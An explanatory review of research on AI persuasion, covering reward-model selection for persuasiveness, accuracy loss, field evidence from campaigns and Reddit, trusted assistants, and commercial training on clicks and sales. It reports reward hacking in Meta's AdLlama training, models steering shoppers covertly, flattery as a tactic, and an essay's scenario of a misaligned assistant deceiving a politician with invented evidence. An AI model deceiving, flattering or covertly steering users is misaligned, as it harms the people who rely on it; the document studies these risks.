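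Suppose a participant says that a congestion charge would hurt low-paid drivers. One candidate reply might express sympathy, another might give figures on how many low-paid workers travel by bus, and a third might change the subject to air pollution. The reward model picks the reply it predicts will leave this person most in favour of the charge, and the score doesn't depend on whether the bus figures are correct.

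The researchers tried this on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. On average, it added 2.3 points to a persuasive impact of 7.3, an increase of about a third. The small version rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. This rise is about the size of the study's headline figure for post-training, a gain of up to 51%.

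The reward model helped the companies' own models much less, making no detectable difference in the second experiment and adding 0.8 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies are very similar to each other, which leaves the reward model little to choose from.

Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them only 0.3 points more persuasive, a gain that could easily be chance. The researchers used 9,270 conversations in which people had moved further than their initial views and backgrounds would predict. Perhaps many of those conversations succeeded because the participant happened to be easy to persuade, so copying the model's side of them did little to improve persuasiveness. The reward model had an advantage because it learned from failed conversations as well as successful ones.

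The reward model also did more than select the replies with the most claims. It raised the number of claims the Llama models made by only about 1.2 per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would explain less than half a point of the 2.3-point gain. It may have selected claims that suited the conversation better, or it may have selected replies for some feature other than their claims.

This procedure is a mild form of direct selection. The researchers trained the reward model on persuasion but used its scores only to choose between replies, not to adjust the persuading model. Full reinforcement learning on those scores could produce a more persuasive model, though it could also produce one that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues give another reason to expect larger gains from a fuller version of the procedure. All the candidate replies in a conversation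 followed the same assigned strategy, so when that strategy was storytelling, the reward model could not choose a reply that used statistics instead.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The biggest effect of post-training in the study came from OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4o. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted views by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. That difference is larger than both the gain from the persuasion reward model in the Llama models and the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. They treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to post-training.

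If they are right, a company's ordinary updates can make a model much more persuasive within seven months. This matters for the question of selection because there is no public sign that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o better at political persuasion. The company may have rewarded answers that users liked, which could have selected for persuasiveness indirectly. Or it may have made the model better at following instructions or recalling facts, with persuasiveness as a by-product.

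OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions, so the comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities or rule out a direct reward for persuasion. The claim that the two versions are the same size rests on outside estimates, and the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company.

The newer version's lead was also largest when the researchers told it to use information, so some of the gain may come from following that instruction more thoroughly. An update that rewarded thoroughness could have this effect without making the model more likely to try to persuade a user who just asks a question.

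### The loss of accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims that the models made in the conversations, then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). All of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate for other models.

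The models were fairly accurate overall, with 81% of claims scoring above 50. But most changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives the change in persuasive impact and in the share of claims rated accurate, both in percentage points.

| Comparison | Persuasive impact | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the persuasion reward model, compared with the same models without it | +2.3 | −2.2 |
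| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations, compared with the same models without that training | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| The most persuasive combinations of model, strategy, training and personal data, compared with the average | +6.5 | −14.0 |

For the last row, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

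The information strategy also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether false claims persuade people better than true ones. False claims might help persuade people, or they might just become more common when a model makes a lot of claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers worked on the study, is also cautious. Its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

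Two results support this explanation. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

The test with made-up information was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic got a different result in 2024, when the instruction that let models invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall of the four it tested. Those arguments were single messages from older models, and readers could not question them.

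If false claims are only a by-product, a developer could penalise them and lose little persuasiveness, but if they help make a model persuasive, rewarding persuasion would keep counteracting the penalty. The imitation result in the table at least shows that accuracy can rise without any loss of persuasiveness. This may be because the researchers removed conversations with the weakest models, most of them small, before choosing examples to imitate.

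### Persuading without working out what the listener thinks

A good human persuader often first asks what the other person knows and cares about. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model needs this ability to be persuasive. They used o3, which OpenAI released in 2025.

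In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all the effects, and the target knows only some. The researchers set up the game so that a target who learns two particular facts will switch to the persuader's proposal, but a target who learns everything will choose a different one, so listing all the facts should fail.

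The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half of the conditions, and had to ask or guess in the other half. The target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person using their own values. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, hidden | Human, hidden | o3, visible | Human, visible |
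|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the target was the program and its knowledge was hidden, o3 did no better than chance, while human persuaders did much better. It disclosed about twice as many facts as they did but asked fewer questions. With real people, o3 rarely asked what they knew or valued, averaging less than one such question per game in the hidden conditions. It still did at least as well as the human persuaders in those conditions, although its leads could be due to chance.

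Moore and colleagues also calculated how the program would have responded to the conversations with real people. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but its arguments would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. The people never ended up with a worse option than the program would have chosen, and sometimes they did better, so the difference doesn't show that they were gullible. People also volunteer information about what they want, which the program did only when asked.

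This fits the strong effect of information in the larger study. A model can persuade many people by telling them a lot, without working out which facts matter to them. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned during training that giving more information earns more reward. That would be indirect selection, but they have no record of how OpenAI trained o3. A simpler explanation they suggest is that o3 may just repeat familiar arguments about the topic.

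In the table, o3 also did much better when it could see a person's values, which seems to conflict with the tiny effect of personal data in the larger study. The game exaggerates the value of this knowledge, because success depends on revealing some facts and withholding others. The samples were also small, with only 18 games behind the 94% figure. The gap between 43% and 94% was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included games they had originally excluded.

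### Arguing back less

Some of a model's persuasiveness may come from how people behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

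Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, or said that it could not really hold an opinion. People have less reason to raise objections when they have no hope of convincing the other side, and those who raise fewer objections seem easier to persuade.

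This could explain part of the AI's lead over human experts in the 2026 experiments, since long, instant replies probably led some participants to guess they were talking to an AI. When the AI was slowed down, it seemed more human and had no lead over the coached debaters. But it also made fewer claims, so those experiments cannot show how much of the change came from people arguing back more.

The effect may be weaker on subjects that people feel more strongly about than the best time of day to exercise. If it extends to politics or shopping, telling people they are talking to an AI could make them easier to persuade, although such warnings are usually meant to do the opposite.

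## Whether persuasion measured in studies carries over to ordinary life

Any campaign or foreign government can now use models that beat expert human persuaders in experiments. If those results carry over to ordinary life, some effect should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked in politics and on social media and found no sign of an effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but doubts they will matter as much as some claim. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

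### Why experiments are easier than campaigns

Participants in an experiment have agreed to give the model their attention, and researchers pay them for it. As Tadepalli points out, the model can send them long, coherent paragraphs, and they tend to trust it by default. Outside a study, most people can close the conversation without losing anything.

Tadepalli also suspects that people who agree to take part don't hold their views very strongly. That is hard to know, since most of them sign up for the money, not the topic. But firmer views seem to move less. In the American part of Lin and colleagues' experiment with voters, reported in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, chatbots supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale when conversations focused on policy. Chatbots supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points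 towards him. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people about 13 points on policy stances. The models and the length of the conversations also differed, so strength of opinion probably explains only part of the difference.

Most experiments also have one persuader arguing one side unopposed. In ordinary life, a voter who hears a good case for a candidate may also see the opponent's adverts and hear a friend's objections. Chatbots won support for both candidates in the voter experiment, so two campaigns with similar models and similar access to voters would cancel out much of each other's effect. Competing messages may also be one reason most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had disappeared when they contacted participants again months later.

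Reaching people also costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes on finding people and getting them to respond. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but it wouldn't make voters more likely to open the message.

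### A strong effect on few people

Suppose a town of 100,000 voters is deciding whether to build a tram line, and supporters use a chatbot to text everyone. Only 2% of voters have a proper conversation with it, but they become 12 points more favourable to the tram. Averaged over all voters, the shift is 2% of 12 points, or 0.24 points.

The supporters also run a radio advert that reaches 60,000 people and makes each of them one point more favourable to the tram, which raises the town's average by 0.6 points. The chatbot is twelve times as persuasive per person reached, but the advert raises the average two and a half times as much. To match the advert, the chatbot would need to talk to 5% of voters.

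This example assumes that the people who reply are as easy to persuade as everyone else, but they may not be. Some are committed supporters, who already agree with the campaign and can't be persuaded much further, and some reply only to tell the campaign to stop texting them.

### What campaigns and influence operations achieved

Real reply rates are about as low as the one in the example. CBS News followed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign sent 23,000 texts through a chatbot in 2026. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with it. Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2%. If each of the 400 conversations in Parsi's campaign had the full laboratory effect of 13 points, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would be about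 0.2 points.

The effect on those 400 people was probably smaller than that. One of Vector's partners told CBS News that the firm trains its chatbot in deep canvassing, which in the 19-model study was less persuasive than a plain instruction. Campaigns usually supply the material the chatbot can draw on, which limits how many facts it can offer. Vector also has a second bot check each answer, so replies are often slow. These are sensible precautions, but they remove some of what made the models persuasive in experiments.

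Campaigns also want these conversations because the chatbots record what voters care about, and one supplier's system scores each person's support from 0 to 100. Parsi himself phoned people whom the chatbot had rated as strongly opposed to him. The CBS News report gives figures for how many people replied and how long some of them stayed, but nobody appears to have measured whether they changed their minds. Vector's partner said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, which suggests that a small group of voters is quite willing to talk.

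Tadepalli puts more weight on the results of the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Republicans then lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

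This is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence about conversations, because viewers can't question an AI-generated advert. If the adverts changed minds early, the later polls would already include the change. The reply rates above could produce a shift of only a few tenths of a point. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and an error that size would easily hide such a shift. The election results therefore don't show whether chatbots persuade hardly anyone outside a study or persuade as well as they do in studies but rarely get the chance.

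Influence operations also struggle to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on five operations that used its models. OpenAI rated each on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, and none scored above 2. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models were older, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so the report may be a poor guide to the best current operations. The scale also doesn't measure persuasion, since a post can spread widely without persuading anybody.

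In a more recent case, the Midas Project discovered hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. It seems likely that they didn't, but he offers no measurement.

### The experiment on Reddit

The best field evidence for strong AI persuasion comes from a University of Zurich study, disclosed in 2025, that probably should not have been run. The researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. The Zurich team counted real changes of mind, whereas OpenAI's earlier figure for GPT-4o, about the 78th percentile, came from paid contractors who rated the quality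 of arguments written for the same kind of post.

Nobody paid the Reddit users to keep reading, and they didn't know they were talking to an AI, which answers one of the sceptics' objections. But everyone who posts on this forum has asked for counterarguments, so a persuader there doesn't have to compete for attention the way a campaign does. We also can't tell from a high rank among Reddit users how many people the accounts persuaded, or for how long.

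The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These invented experiences may explain some of their success. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. After the backlash, the university said the researchers would not publish their findings, so the 98th percentile figure is difficult to check.

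Even so, Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch gives more weight to the absence of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. This conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues less than it seems to, because Linch counts getting attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies as part of persuasion. A model could easily beat a canvasser in a 14-minute chat and still be worse than a good politician at all three.

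### Assistants that people already trust

The obstacles that campaigns face mostly don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Their users start the conversation, often because they want advice, and come back the next day. If people are easier to persuade when they trust the source, experiments with an anonymous chatbot could understate how persuasive a familiar assistant can be.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* develops this argument for future systems that outperform people at all remote work. It argues that a powerful assistant will be right so often that trusting it is in the user's interest, and that the user will have no particular reason to suspect the one claim that is false. The essay therefore rejects the comparison with a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

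The essay's main example is a politician whose AI wants her to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, so now she listens when it disagrees with her. Over a month, the AI shows her real and invented evidence against the adviser. When she asks for the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find. A think tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm the story, but the same AI has influenced those too. She could check everything herself, but that is slow, and rivals who trust their AI would get ahead of her.

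Much of this would not require an outright lie. An assistant that summarises the news, arguments and incoming mail can change someone's mind by choosing what to include. Competing messages weaken the influence of a campaign's chatbot, but they might reach this politician only after the assistant has summarised them.

The author assumes a pessimistic case, in which the AI is trying hard to persuade people of particular falsehoods and may cooperate with other AIs to do it. Even then, the author expects it to convince people of slightly outlandish claims but not absurd ones. Human advisers similarly have agendas, good track records and influence over politicians, but they can't talk politicians into just anything, partly because politicians can compare one adviser with another. So the argument depends heavily on whether people will still have sources of information that their AI hasn't shaped.

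### Trust in an assistant that is often wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a small part of this argument. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up.

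The first four conversations gave the model a track record. With some students it argued only for correct answers, with others only for wrong ones, and with a third group it argued for the correct answer half the time. After every conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

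In that last conversation, the reliable model persuaded 95% of students, the half-reliable one persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance. The students had noticed the errors, since their estimates of how often the model was wrong matched its record fairly well. But they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

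A good record also gave the model a chance to mislead people. When the reliable model argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, it persuaded the student 96% of the time, though this figure comes from only 24 students. Across all three groups, students were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling students the correct answers, the model's record made no clear difference. Across four experiments, people followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time when they received feedback, compared with 38% and 48% when they didn't. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because some later experiments ended with a question that people felt sure about.

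Most questions people bring to a chatbot are closer to the version without feedback. Someone who takes its advice on a job application and gets rejected can't tell whether the advice was bad, and someone who asks about history or a quarrel with a friend may never find out whether the answer was right.

This supports the essay's claim that people often fail to notice when an assistant misleads them. It gives less support to the idea that a long record of good advice steadily builds trust. People relied heavily on the models from the start, and their reliance mostly fell when they saw evidence of errors. Without feedback, a perfect record did not increase people's reliance on the model. All five conversations took place in one sitting, averaging 1.2 minutes each in the first experiment, which is very different from a year of daily use. Jones and colleagues say that experiments with unfamiliar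 chatbots could err in either direction. Regular use might make people more trusting, or it might teach them when to be careful.

Two other results suggest that assistants have some advantages over human advisers. In the fourth experiment, people followed a model 83% of the time and another participant 65% of the time, and a good record helped the model more than it helped the participant. Flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, but it matters here because training on users' approval could encourage flattery.

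Even a slight tendency to steer people who wanted advice could have a large total effect in an everyday assistant, because the assistant would reach far more people than a campaign's chatbot does.

### Observations that would decide between the two cases

A campaign could test whether the laboratory effect holds outside a study by texting voters and randomising those who reply. Half would get a chatbot that argues for the candidate, and the other half would get one that only explains where and when to vote. Comparing everyone the campaign texts with everyone it doesn't would be harder, because the average difference might be a few tenths of a point, which would take hundreds of thousands of survey answers to detect. If voters who got the persuasive chatbot moved about as much as people do in experiments, the main obstacle to persuasion would be getting people's attention, and any organisation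 that already had an audience could expect strong effects. If they hardly moved, much of the effect in experiments would come from paid participants and artificial conditions.

The argument about trusted assistants needs a longer test. Researchers could recruit volunteers to use an assistant for several months, telling them that it will slant its answers on a few topics but not which topics. A comparison group would use the same assistant without the slant. The argument would gain support if the two groups' views kept moving apart, and if the same slanted answer moved regular users more than new ones. It would be weakened if regular users learned to discount the assistant, or if other sources kept reversing the shift in their views. AI companies already have the users, so they could run this experiment far more easily than anyone else.

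## Why persuasion is valuable in marketing, sales and investment pitches

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, but businesses spend far more on persuasion than political campaigns do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that advertisers worldwide would spend $513 billion online in 2025. If a model writes better adverts, some of that money is likely to go to its developer, so AI developers have a commercial reason to train for persuasion.

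### Work judged by its effect on an audience

An advert that nobody acts on has failed, however accurate it is. Several other kinds of professional work also depend largely on persuading people, whereas an accountant's figures can be right even if the client dislikes them.

| Work | What counts as success | How soon the result comes | How far success depends on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Clicks and purchases | Minutes to weeks | Hardly at all for a click, more for a purchase the buyer can return |
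| Sales message or chat | An order, a booking or an enquiry | Minutes to months | False claims can lead to refunds, complaints and lost customers |
| Grant proposal | Funding | Months | Reviewers can check past work and methods, but not promised results |
| Investment pitch | A meeting, then money | Weeks for the meeting, years for the return | Investors can check past sales and contracts, but not forecasts |
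| Consultant's presentation | The client accepts the advice and hires the firm again | Days for acceptance, often years for the results | Little at first, more if the client can trace later results to the advice |

In marketing, sales and investment pitches, the audience usually decides before anyone can know whether every claim was true. Suppose a consultant recommends that a bakery chain close its own flour mill. The board accepts the advice that afternoon and pays the fee within a month. It may take two years to find out whether buying flour elsewhere saves money, and even then a rise in wheat prices could hide the answer. A developer training a model on the results of such work would find it much easier to collect data on the board's approval than on the savings.

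Adverts and sales chats produce huge numbers of results within minutes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a GPT-3-era essay that its author labels speculation, argues that such feedback could make AI persuasion improve quickly. Propagandists used to learn from slow and noisy signals, whereas software can learn constantly from a whole population. The essay names advertising as an obvious use, and Meta has since built a modest version of a system that learns from this feedback.

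### How Meta trained a model on clicks

Meta gives advertisers a tool that rewrites their adverts. The advertiser types in some text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. The first model behind this tool imitated a set of good examples. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, then trained a new model, AdLlama, on records of what Facebook users had clicked:

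1. They collected adverts for which the advertiser had written several texts but kept the picture, title and target audience the same. They kept only English texts that users had seen at least 2,000 times.
2. They paired texts from the same advert and marked the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, as the preferred one. This gave them about 7 million pairs.
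3. They trained a reward model to score texts so that a larger gap in score meant a more confident prediction about which would get more clicks. If two texts score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the first one wins is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.
4. They used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write texts that scored highly. They subtracted a penalty for length, because the model tended to write too much, and another for drifting too far from the model they had started with.

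Suppose a bookshop runs two versions of an ad with the same picture but different text. "Come and browse our novels" gets clicks from 3% of the people who see it, and "Our biggest sale ever" gets clicks from 4%. The second text becomes the preferred example for training, whether or not the sale is the shop's biggest. The reward doesn't measure accuracy, so the advertiser, who has to select a text before it can run, may be the only person who checks the claim.

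The reward model was fairly weak. On pairs it had not seen, it picked the more successful text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If training went on too long, AdLlama's scores kept rising while its writing became repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. To avoid it, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and some human ratings to help choose an earlier version of the model.

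They then ran a ten-week experiment with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024. About half were given AdLlama, and the rest were given an imitation model built on the same small version of Llama 2. The AdLlama group's click-through rate was about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for the other group, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies an interval from under 1% to about 13% for that increase, so the true gain could be very small. The AdLlama group also created 18.5% more variations of their adverts.

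This is direct selection in a commercial product. The developer added a reward for getting people to click, and people clicked more, as that explanation predicts. But some of the gain may have another cause, because Facebook tends to show the best-performing variations. Advertisers who supply more variations could therefore get more clicks even if the average text is no more persuasive.

A click is also weak evidence of persuasion, since it may show only curiosity. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred purchases, but these are too rare to give a clear signal about each text. They trained AdLlama once, on old data, and suggest that later versions could keep learning from the results of their own adverts. They think the method would also suit marketing emails, product descriptions and customer support.

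### AI shopping and sales assistants

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a shopping assistant could steer a customer. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it afterwards. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

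Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they spotted the promotion. The second figure is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed no promotion were scored as zero.

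| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

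The share of people who chose a sponsored book changed little when a chat replaced the search page, but it more than doubled when the model was told to persuade. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on that share, but the data can't rule out a modest benefit, and the labelled version ran in a second experiment three weeks after the unlabelled one. The five models did not differ significantly from each other.

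The models rarely made things up. They mostly praised the sponsored books, tailored the praise to the reader, and described the other books flatly or with caveats. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model undersold the alternatives. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a model can steer a customer effectively without saying anything a fact-checker would mark as false.

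Participants could swap their book for $1, and those a model had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. The swaps also show that the choice didn't matter much to many people, since roughly two-thirds in every version of the experiment preferred $1 to a book that typically cost about $7. People might be much harder to steer when they are spending their own money on a laptop or a pension.

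The researchers changed only the models' instructions, so a shop could get this much persuasion from a general-purpose model without training it. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) claims that training a model for sales adds more. His company's sales agent, Javo, is an open Qwen model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of that training paired replies from similar points in different conversations and favoured the one after which the customer moved towards buying. This is direct selection again, with progress towards a sale as the reward.

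Between May and September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent running on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors were assigned to the site's own chat staff. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, 21.6% more bought something, booked or became a sales lead with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Javo did about as well as the human staff and cost $0.06 per conversation, compared with $3.40 for the staff.

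These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he says he did not register the study or have it independently reviewed. His design counts Javo as equally good if it falls no more than 10% short of human staff, but his results use a limit of 7%. Javo passes either test. More worryingly, his figures imply that sites earned about 6% less per visitor with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent at all, which is odd because only 8% of visitors ever messaged the agent.

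Tannenbaum also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues on a large retail platform, where a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no service. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse. Some of that gain probably came from answering questions that would otherwise have stopped people from buying, which is fairly harmless persuasion.

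### Pitches to investors

The evidence on investment pitches is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) took ten business plans submitted to a European start-up accelerator, five from accepted applicants and five from rejected ones, and had GPT-3.5 write an alternative version of each. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI-written plans as in those of the accepted entrepreneurs. But the sample was small, and the model is several generations old.

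*Ghost Framing Theory* (2026) reports a more dramatic result from a survey by Clarify Capital, a finance company. The company showed 250 investors and 250 business owners pitch decks written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. Eighty percent found the AI decks more convincing, and respondents were three times as likely to say they would invest after reading them. However, this is a company's own survey, reported second-hand, and people who said they would invest might not actually do so.

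Neither study can show whether persuasive AI pitches lead investors to fund worse companies. Investors normally question the founders and check the accounts before investing, so a well-written deck may win a meeting but make little difference to whether they invest. *Ghost Framing Theory* cites interviews in which junior staff at investment firms also used language models to check pitch decks' claims about market size.

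Csaszar and colleagues also found that a language model's ratings of business plans correlated with those of experienced investors. A developer could therefore reward a model for pitches that an AI grader rates highly, without waiting years to see which companies succeed.

### How OpenAI grades professional work

Many business customers want a model that can produce a whole report or presentation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this ability. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task comes with a human expert's completed work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed about 71% of the time.

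The experts judged correctness, but many also considered structure, style, formatting and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, from 2025, matching or beating the human in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for appearance, such as the layout of its slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, especially the formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Models most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, so the experts did not ignore mistakes. But a developer can still raise a model's score by making its work look better.

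Suppose a bicycle helmet company asks for a ten-slide investment pitch and supplies its sales records. An expert can check that the revenue slide matches the records, that the growth rate is correct and that the deck covers what investors usually ask about. With an hour, the expert might also look up the size of the helmet market. But nobody can check in an hour whether sales will triple by 2029, or whether a promised deal with a cycling chain will go through.

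The expert also can't tell whether the pitch would work, because no investor sees the deck and even a professional who writes pitches can only guess how one would react. GDPval leaves out communication between people, so nobody asks the difficult question that would expose a weak forecast. Its grades measure whether another professional approves of the work rather than whether the work persuades.

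GDPval is an evaluation, but a company that wants a high score has reason to train for whatever the graders like, which could indirectly select for persuasiveness. A confident slide might win the comparison because the grader doesn't have time to find the weak assumption it hides. Expert reviews do catch some serious faults, though they can't reveal a flaw that every expert missed. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time.

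### When an explanation convinces but doesn't help

A client who pays for advice wants to make a better decision. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether persuasive explanations help people do so. Each of the 320 participants made 20 judgements about either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o gave a prediction for each judgement and was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

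The explanations made no significant difference to how often people were right, although people who saw a neutral explanation followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction. An analysis not planned in advance suggests this didn't help because explanations increased reliance on the model's wrong predictions at least as much as on its correct ones.

More persuasive wording did not make people follow the model more. The extremely persuasive explanations, which included exaggerated language, seemed to work less well than the neutral ones, perhaps because people distrusted them. So the study is better evidence about plausible explanations than about persuasive style. It also used an older model whose explanations people could only read, so a newer model that could answer questions might have a different effect.

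A clear explanation can make a client more likely to accept a recommendation without making the recommendation any better, which is a problem for anyone who judges advice by how convincing it sounds. A consultant who is paid when the client accepts benefits from this, and so does a developer whose reward is the client's approval.

### Whether customers' demand leads developers to train for persuasion

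Businesses will pay more for a model that gets people to buy, and developers can train such a model on the businesses' records of clicks and sales. A developer who refuses to train for persuasion may lose customers to one who is willing. Even a small gain can be valuable, such as a 6.7% rise in click-through rate for a company that spends millions on adverts. *Persuasion Tools* makes the same point about a tool that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed.

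The argument already seems right for specialised products. Meta trained its model on clicks, and Tannenbaum's company says it trained Javo on progress towards sales. It is less clear that the argument applies to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. If a salesperson asks an assistant to write an email and sends it from her own account, the developer may never learn whether the customer bought anything. The developer is more likely to learn whether the salesperson liked the draft, and training on that would reward approval. Customers also have less reason to pay for special training if an ordinary model already sells well when told to, as Salvi and colleagues found.

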